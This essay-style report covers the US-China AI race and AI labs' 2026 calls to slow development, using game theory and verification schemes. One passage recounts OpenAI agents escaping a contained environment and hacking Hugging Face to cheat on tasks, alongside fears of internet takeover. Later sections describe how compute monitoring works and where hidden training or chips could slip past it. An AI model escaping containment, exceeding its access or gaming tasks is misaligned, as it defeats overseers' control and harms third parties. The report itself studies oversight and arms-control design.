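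Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, promised to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and sell American AI abroad. It did not set a goal of building AGI. The following month David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had proved wrong. He preferred to measure victory by how much of the world used American chips and models. A race for market share would matter even if AGI were decades away.

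In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI and government data. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, and a Chinese official who noticed only the comparison could have mistaken the mission for the AGI programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a year earlier. Government budgets don't show whether the United States is pursuing AGI, because private companies pay for most of the frontier research. The Pentagon's request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles.

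In September 2026, when reporters asked Trump whether AI should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing the lead to China would be a national security threat. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quoted both men in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Trump's answer could mean that he mainly fears being overtaken, in which case he might slow down if he were sure that China would too, or that he wants to stay ahead for its own sake, in which case he would not.

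Trump's choice of words makes American intentions harder to read. He announced that month that government documents would call AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). The White House said that Xi Jinping had agreed to the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But in the Chinese account of their November meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" and only Trump uses "super intelligence". An American statement about superintelligence may now refer to a chatbot, a weapon or the technology that could escape human control, so Chinese analysts can learn little from the word.

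American policy on chips has also changed direction. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a second-tier AI processor, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that expected AGI within a few years and feared losing to China would have had good reason to refuse. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision as evidence that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

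### What Beijing pays for

Chinese policy is mostly about using AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, public services and scientific research, and sets no target date for AGI. The state has also put more money into chips than into AI itself. A chip fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), nearly six times as much as the national AI fund created in January 2025.

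Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress" because of both what Beijing wants and the constraints on the industry. They compete to make models that are cheap, that anyone can download, and that are used in factories and everyday products. A country could lead in all three without being first to AGI.

Chinese leaders have not ignored AGI, however. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request, so an American reader's impression of China's ambitions may depend on which meaning the translator chooses.

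### Ambition without enough chips

Some of China's leading AI companies are much clearer about their aims. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, about a quarter of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026 alone.

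In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that there was at most a 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years, partly because those labs had far more computing power. A company short of computing power would release cheap, efficient models even if it would rather train enormous ones.

Limited access to chips makes it hard to tell what Chinese developers want, but the H200 decision came close to a test. Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips for 2026, according to Reuters. Chinese officials then held up imports and told firms to buy only when necessary, though they later approved some purchases. The companies evidently wanted the hardware, while the government was willing to make them wait to help China's own chip industry. The delay makes sense if Beijing thinks AGI is ten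 years away, but it is strange if Beijing thinks AGI is two years away and wants to be first. Officials had also said they suspected American chips might contain back doors, which could be another reason for the delay.

By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 chip and guessing that China's own chips were "many years behind". Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, at least until the new American rules, so few orders don't necessarily mean little interest in frontier AI.

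### What each side believes about the other

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some of these people believe the story and that others exaggerate it for commercial gain. They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, though there are exceptions, such as a March 2025 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to what China says and does in public.

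Chinese experts have criticised American talk of a race. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told *Global Times* that Americans worry China will catch up faster if they slow down. Xin also said that containing China is pushing safety aside. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that preserved the American lead, China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

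According to these critics, the United States is racing preemptively, because it expects China to race. If they are right, reassurance from China could help. But no one in the article suggests that China should slow down too. Xin instead warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Germany had little interest in a naval holiday for a similar reason, since it would have kept Britain ahead. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, said that the United States would not constrain China's progress. Such criticism, like any appeal for calm, is weak evidence of China's own plans.

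Each side describes itself as responding to the other. American politicians say that if the United States pauses, China will overtake it, while Chinese commentators say the United States is trying to hold China back. Neither claim is much evidence of whether the other government expects AGI soon.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published a commentary that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The second, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set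 up a new AI safety*, 2026). Both leaders rejected American lab leaders' calls for a slower pace, and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Bessent later said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

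The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed this principle only for nuclear weapons. The Chinese account mentions Xi's wish to keep AI under human control but no military agreement. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. Three days before they met, the United States announced its new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to stay ahead.

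None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and neither government could use them to find out whether the other had started a crash programme. The incident channel could keep a country from mistaking an accident with a rival's AI for a deliberate attack. It could also cause alarm, since a government that warns its rival about a dangerous new model reveals that it has one.

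### Can one side's mistake be enough?

Suppose neither country is racing, but American intelligence wrongly concludes that China probably is. With the usual payoffs (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe) and a 20% risk of catastrophe, the United States should race if it puts the chance that China is racing above 56%. The table shows the consequences.

| What happens | American payoff | Chinese payoff |
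|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The United States races by mistake | −1.00 | −2.60 |
| China races in response | −1.80 | −1.80 |

One government's false belief is enough to start a race that both have good reason to continue. Suppose the United States starts racing because its analysts wrongly report that China will race. China then makes no mistake by joining, because the American race is real and joining improves China's payoff from −2.60 to −1.80. The analysts now see the Chinese race they had predicted. Even proof that their first report was wrong would not give the United States a reason to stop, because it would now lose by stopping alone.

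If the United States starts racing because it wrongly believes China is racing, it would gain by stopping, but only if it discovers the mistake before China responds. That could take a while, since American intelligence needed three years to correct its estimate of the missile gap. China might also respond before the American race begins. If Chinese leaders learn that Washington believes China is racing, they can foresee an American race and start their own first. They could do the same if they wrongly thought Washington believed this.

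Disbelief in AGI can interrupt a self-fulfilling race. A government that thinks AGI is science fiction will not join a rival's rush to build it, though it may still compete to win AI customers or develop military uses. Rendall and colleagues think such complacency could also reduce the risk of a preventive war, although it leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

China might also be too far behind to respond. Suppose that if China joined the race, American labs would hurry, raising the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. China should then join only if its chance of winning is above about 27%. If AGI were three to five years away, a Chinese leader who accepted Lin's estimate of 20% or less would stay out. But if losing were worth −5 to China instead of −1, a 5% chance of winning would justify joining. Chip restrictions reduce China's chance of winning, while American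 talk of dominance may make losing look worse, so the two can work against each other.

But if the American president is determined to race whatever China does, the false report is not the cause of his decision, and better intelligence about China would not change it.

### When the response is an attack

A state that fears losing a race to AGI could attack its rival's project instead of speeding up its own. In the papers from Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker could not test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that an American AGI would soon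 neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might attack the project before it was finished.

Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which each side has to guess what the other has. Her argument depends on openness, but a government that races because it fears a rival has strong reasons to hide its progress. A fast, secret race would give the rival more to guess about and less time to check. Miles Brundage warns in his paper that speed is dangerous in itself because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

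Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in a race to superintelligence. The United States might start a race and be overtaken. The race might cause a war, for example if each side overestimated its own strength, or if one did not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Or humans might lose control of superintelligence because competition had left too little time to make it safe. A country that raced on a mistaken belief would face all three dangers without the usual excuse that its rival had left it no choice.

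### What evidence would reveal a mistaken race?

Historians could identify a race of this kind by the order of events. They would find American assessments that China had a crash programme, Chinese records from the same years showing that it had none, and later Chinese decisions to start one in response to American actions. If the Chinese programme predated the American acceleration, the American fear would have been justified. Such records may stay secret for decades.

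Outsiders could look for earlier signs, such as Beijing dropping its objections to foreign chips, moving computing power from everyday services to a few enormous training runs, or stopping its companies from publishing their best models. Spending on Chinese chipmaking would be poor evidence, because a country that cannot buy the chips it needs has reason to make its own whether or not it expects AGI.

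The commission's November 2024 call for a Manhattan Project was close to an ideal test of whether American ambition alone would lead China to race, since it didn't change the technology or the terms of trade. Almost two years later, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first.

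## Did the lab leaders' calls for a slower pace in 2026 change the race?

The heads of AI labs post their fears about rivals online, while governments usually keep such fears secret. On 12 September 2026, leaders of four competing American labs said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. If each lab had been racing mainly because it expected the others to, news like this should have let them all slow down.

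### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct, though he thought the details needed work.

Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The second was limits on the rate of progress, which companies in democratic countries would have to set together, with government help because antitrust law might forbid some kinds of coordination. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also argued that labs in democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects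 would otherwise overtake them.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but the US lead over China may be too short to allow that. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were only about three months behind the leading models. If the real lead is that short, a year's delay is possible only if China slows down too or chip restrictions hold it back. Amodei wants the United States to pursue both.

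The others attached their own conditions, which *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) described a few days later. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. That summer, Musk had suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have an incentive to keep one another honest. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry.

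Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, writing that every lab already had the incentive and ability to move at whatever pace was safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, said that market forces were enough.

One lab's refusal to slow down can give the others much less reason to do so. With the usual payoffs and a 15% risk of catastrophe, a lab with a single rival should hold back if it is at least 63% sure that the rival will too. A lab with four rivals that decide independently would have to be about 89% sure of each. After Zuckerberg's statement, it could hardly be that sure of Meta, although it could ignore Meta if it thought the company was too far behind to win.

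David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, responded the same night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had wanted only an election-season trick or "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they bind. But a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may lose by slowing down alone, so its refusal to go first would not prove Sacks right.

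### What had changed beforehand

For months, some people at the labs had wanted a slower pace. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI thought no single lab should decide the pace. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

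Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the statement. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki also called for shared triggers that would let labs slow down at the same time instead of waiting for each other. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, explained his support in game-theory terms, saying the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need a way to coordinate.

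That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on tasks they had been given. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

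On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

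Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind are both about the technology, not his rivals. But news of danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If the summer's events raised a lab's estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%, the lab would start to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it should still race unless it was fairly sure its rivals would hold back too. A lab without that assurance would call for everyone to slow down and then carry on much as before. The same events also made Amodei think AGI was closer, which by itself would favour racing, but they made him more afraid of what the labs were building.

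The speed of the endorsements is weaker evidence than it looks that the lab leaders reassured each other. The day before the essay appeared, Altman had told *Fortune* that he expected the leaders to meet and make a plan. That week he had also told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown, but that the other labs might not all agree. The leaders were probably responding at least as much to the same incidents, and to a Congress that had become interested in the subject seven weeks before an election, as to each other.

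### What the labs did next

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On 29 September he brought the companies to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Under the accord, each company should have four levels of checks on its AI, among them evaluators from outside the company and oversight by independent board members. Meta and Nvidia signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They could do so without changing their position because the accord leaves companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only a start.

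OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products that day, designed to make AI more persistent and independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, although Altman had postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month.

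A slowdown would show up late in releases, because a lab that slowed its research in September might still have finished models to sell in November. It would show up even later in spending, because companies sign contracts for chips and power years ahead. Late suppliers caused Microsoft's cut in October, so it isn't a sign of restraint.

The clearest slowdown came from Anthropic. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company had decided to delay its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90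 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculated that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, the waiting periods will have delayed it by 84 days. The delay would be that long only if all progress stopped during each wait, but the rule applies only to the newest model, so researchers can continue with older ones. The table illustrates how much delay each wait would cause, depending on how fast research goes with older models.

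| Waiting period | Delay if research stops | Delay at half speed | Delay at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| 60 days | 60 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 18 days |

At 80% speed, six generations of Anthropic's rule would buy about 17 days.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. If each project carried its own risk, a lab that stopped would make everyone safer. But if the others would soon build the same thing anyway, stopping would gain the world little time, though the lab's example might still persuade governments to act. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to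 believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### A limit in search of a measure

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

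They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which was Pachocki's idea. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Labs can calculate it easily, and it doesn't depend on a particular set of exam questions.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

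This exchange was more useful than the endorsements in September. A lab cannot match a rival's restraint unless it can see how fast the rival is moving, and Kaplan's figures gave OpenAI a little of that information. But labs that improve their models in different ways will find different limits convenient, and by 5 December the two companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

### Why did so little follow?

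If the labs were in a coordination game and lacked only assurance that the others would slow down too, they should have offered to slow down together, refused to slow down much alone, and matched whatever steps they could verify. Much of what they did fits this pattern. Anthropic accepts a two-week wait for itself but wants a law to make everyone wait two or three months. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within days, but that promise was easy to make, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a delayed training run.

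Amodei's second essay also describes labs influencing one another. He says that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence induces others to race. Both may be true, because other labs can copy a lab's caution as well as its speed.

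In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin writes that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, that is a coordination game, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even with that assurance. The labs' calls for legislation fit either game, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would still support a law that bound everyone. Google's releases and OpenAI's fundraising also fit either game.

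Anthropic's six-week delay fits neither game very well, since a lab that expects its rivals to race should not slow down alone in either. The delay may have done the company little harm, or Anthropic may have been trying to start a mutual slowdown by going first, which can work when rivals notice quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outsiders could better judge these explanations if they knew whether the chips meant for pretraining were idle, serving customers or being used for another kind of training.

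Sceptics doubt that the statements were really about slowing the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he asked everyone to slow down. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If the labs mainly wanted to influence politicians, their statements should have required little sacrifice and been timed to political events. The September statements largely fit this pattern.

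But AI stocks fell after the September statements, and Altman gave up a share sale that year. Three of Anthropic's rivals endorsed a slowdown that might have preserved its lead. Both companies also made more detailed proposals after the November election, although the prospect of a new law still gave them a reason to lobby. Amodei's waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models first, so it would be an odd way to capture a regulator. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day he announced the 14-day version, so investors evidently did not expect a wait of that length to cost much.

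Political motives can explain why the leaders spoke in September, and a lack of assurance that rivals would also slow down can explain why they then did so little. The record is also compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, at least for Meta and perhaps for others that endorsed the essay. Anthropic's delay ends in January, and what happens next should help distinguish these explanations. If evaluators confirm that the delay was real, and OpenAI or Google then postpones a training run without being forced to by a law or an accident, a prisoner's dilemma will be much less plausible. If they instead use the six-week delay to catch up, Anthropic will have less reason to go first again.

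## Can promises, openness and inspection keep rivals from racing?

When four lab leaders endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, none could prove they meant it. A lab in a coordination game would hold back if it were confident enough that its rivals would too. Promises, published information and inspections might give labs that confidence without changing the value of winning.

### Why a promise may prove nothing

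In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected to relying on talk in games like this. Whatever a player plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back. A lab that intends to race would therefore make the same promise as one that intends to hold back, so a rival could learn nothing from the promise.

Baliga and Sjöström show that the objection rules out the most obvious solution, in which the sides most inclined to race say "hawk" and all the others say "dove". Rivals of a side that said "hawk" would arm in self-defence, so hawks would do better to say "dove". If fear can spread to everyone through the multiplier effect, any scheme with a single cutoff like this ends in a race.

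Their own solution has two dividing lines. Take the earlier arms race example, in which a side loses 10 if it holds back while its rival races, gains 0.1 if it races alone, and pays a private cost between 0 and 8 to race. Only 1.25% of sides are determined racers, but without talk everyone races. Now let both sides announce "dove" or "hawk" before they choose. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's formulas divide the sides into three groups:

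- Very tough sides, with costs below 1.20 (15% of sides), say "dove" and then race.
- Fairly tough sides, with costs from 1.20 to 1.72 (7%), say "hawk".
- Normal sides, with costs above 1.72 (78%), say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in return.

If both sides say "hawk", both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not a determined racer. If one side says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both race. The table shows what a side from each group can expect from each strategy.

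| Cost of racing | Say "hawk" | Say "dove" and mean it | Say "dove" and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (very tough) | −0.47 | −1.53 | −0.42 |
| 1.5 (fairly tough) | −1.40 | −1.59 | −1.42 |
| 5 (normal) | −4.67 | −1.82 | −4.92 |

A fairly tough side, in the middle group, says "hawk" because it cares most about matching its rival. It doesn't dislike racing enough to risk being deceived, but it would rather hold back if its rival did. By saying "hawk", it learns exactly what will happen. A normal side, by contrast, dislikes racing so much that it accepts the risk of deception, and a very tough side wants to catch normal sides off guard.

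Once the middle group has identified itself, fear can no longer spread through it from the very tough sides to the normal ones. A normal side that hears "dove" faces a 16% chance of being deceived, which isn't quite enough to make it race. Talk works better when fewer sides are determined to race.

| Determined racers | Both hold back | One side races against a side that trusted it |
|---|---|---|
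| 1.25% | 62% | 23% |
| 0.125% | 85% | 11% |
| 0.0125% | 95% | 4% |

Without talk, everyone would race in all three cases. Baliga and Sjöström prove that with talk, the chance of a race falls towards zero as determined racers become rarer. Some deception is unavoidable, because a determined racer will never warn its victim. They cite Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's and later broke the agreement. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before concluding arms control agreements with it.

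The arrangement fails when determined racers are too common. In the example, it stops working once the gain from racing alone exceeds about 0.6, at which point about 7.6% of sides are determined racers. Baliga and Sjöström say their result does not apply if moving first brings a large advantage, since the game is then probably a prisoner's dilemma. If labs believe that a few months' head start on AGI would be decisive, their promises do little to prevent a race. Even under good conditions, there is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores the other's promises.

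### Public pledges and private channels

A promise is more informative if the sender has to give something up to make it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet generation after generation, each with an unreliable memory of the previous encounter. Some groups always fight, and the rest prefer peace if they expect it. Before each meeting, one side can send the other a private reassurance.

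If a reassurance requires no sacrifice from the sender, it conveys nothing, for the reason Aumann gave. (Baliga and Sjöström avoid this because in their model both sides talk and both then act.) If the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends the reassurance. Suppose that mutual peace is worth 1, a surprise attack 0.5 and being attacked −1, and that an alarmed sender sees a 40% chance that the other group always fights. If the sacrifice is between 0.2 and 0.6, peaceful senders sometimes make it and keep their word. Some aggressive senders make it too, but a peaceful receiver still trusts the message often enough to prevent some conflicts.

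If a reassurance leaks, everyone may permanently expect whatever follows, whether peace or conflict. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov use the term "peace trap" for the case where everyone comes to expect peace and keeps it. Either outcome is possible, however small the chance of a leak. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges when audiences are likely to rally around a first success, and private channels otherwise.

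They also conclude that leaked failures make conflicts last longer, but their argument is weak because it relies on a case in which even peaceful senders offer reassurance and then attack. A receiver who understood this would never cooperate.

If a lab offered privately to delay a training run, a rival's refusal would not become a public failure. But there are several leading labs, and a private promise to one would not reassure the rest. Secret talks between competitors could also break antitrust law. Anthropic announced its six-week delay publicly, so everyone will know if no other lab responds.

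### What inspectors can see

Inspection gives rivals evidence, so they don't have to rely on each other's word. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would provide further clues.

They also argue that inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In a coordination game, a state breaks an agreement only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to break it, so inspection only has to make the state confident enough that its rival will comply. For example, in the earlier game with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a loss of 5 for the loser, a state should hold back if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 50% sure. If an inspection that would catch 60% of secret projects, without false alarms,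 finds nothing, the state should then be 71% sure.

However, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. This would make arms control hard for AI in general, since armies and civilians use much the same systems. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this argument, think a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish from other uses of AI, especially if states kept its chips separate from the chips running military AI.

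Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to check all computing power above that threshold, so the agreement must specify which types of chip to track. The paper covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether a state could also cheat with consumer graphics chips.

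*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This method can't find a smuggled chip that its owner keeps offline, but people who know about the chip might reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes interviews and protection for whistleblowers, since even a secret data centre needs operators, suppliers and air-conditioning technicians.

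The next problem is to learn what known chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors can visit data centres using existing methods, but visits take a lot of labour and leave chips unchecked in between. The most demanding checks, including short-notice visits and taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible.

Instruments could monitor data centres continuously. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. When the training run is long, this method detects most such attempts within a day. It relies on many chips working in step, so it might miss other kinds of training.

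*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, without requiring two rivals to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need a way to tell from these records whether the operator had kept to the agreement.

Better training methods are the hardest thing to monitor, because researchers can develop them with far fewer chips than a frontier model needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on monitored chips cannot prevent such research in small, secret data centres. The checks can, however, keep the new methods out of the largest known data centres, where they would be most useful. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if better methods made training runs much smaller, or if developers could spread a run across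 many sites.

### An agreement with a clock

Even an agreement that inspectors can check may become harder to keep over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because by then it has many more chips. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the violation and respond.

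Without monitoring, the two governments in this model are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time, 1.0 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If the rival detects a secret advance in time, it resumes work too, and both get 1.0. Advancing secretly is therefore no better than mutual restraint once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

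Reaching 32% in less time requires more intensive monitoring, which costs both governments more. Intensity in the table is the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect an ongoing violation.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Detections needed per month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
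| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each government can get a payoff of 1.0 by refusing the agreement and racing. Cooperation is therefore possible only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh its benefits.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then the pause is due to end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs a month to restart its research after an alarm, cooperation ends at month 14.8.

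Safety research can also make cooperation last longer. If the follower agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify that it does, the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint falls. In the example, it falls from 10% to 6.8%. This makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation can last until month 25.5.

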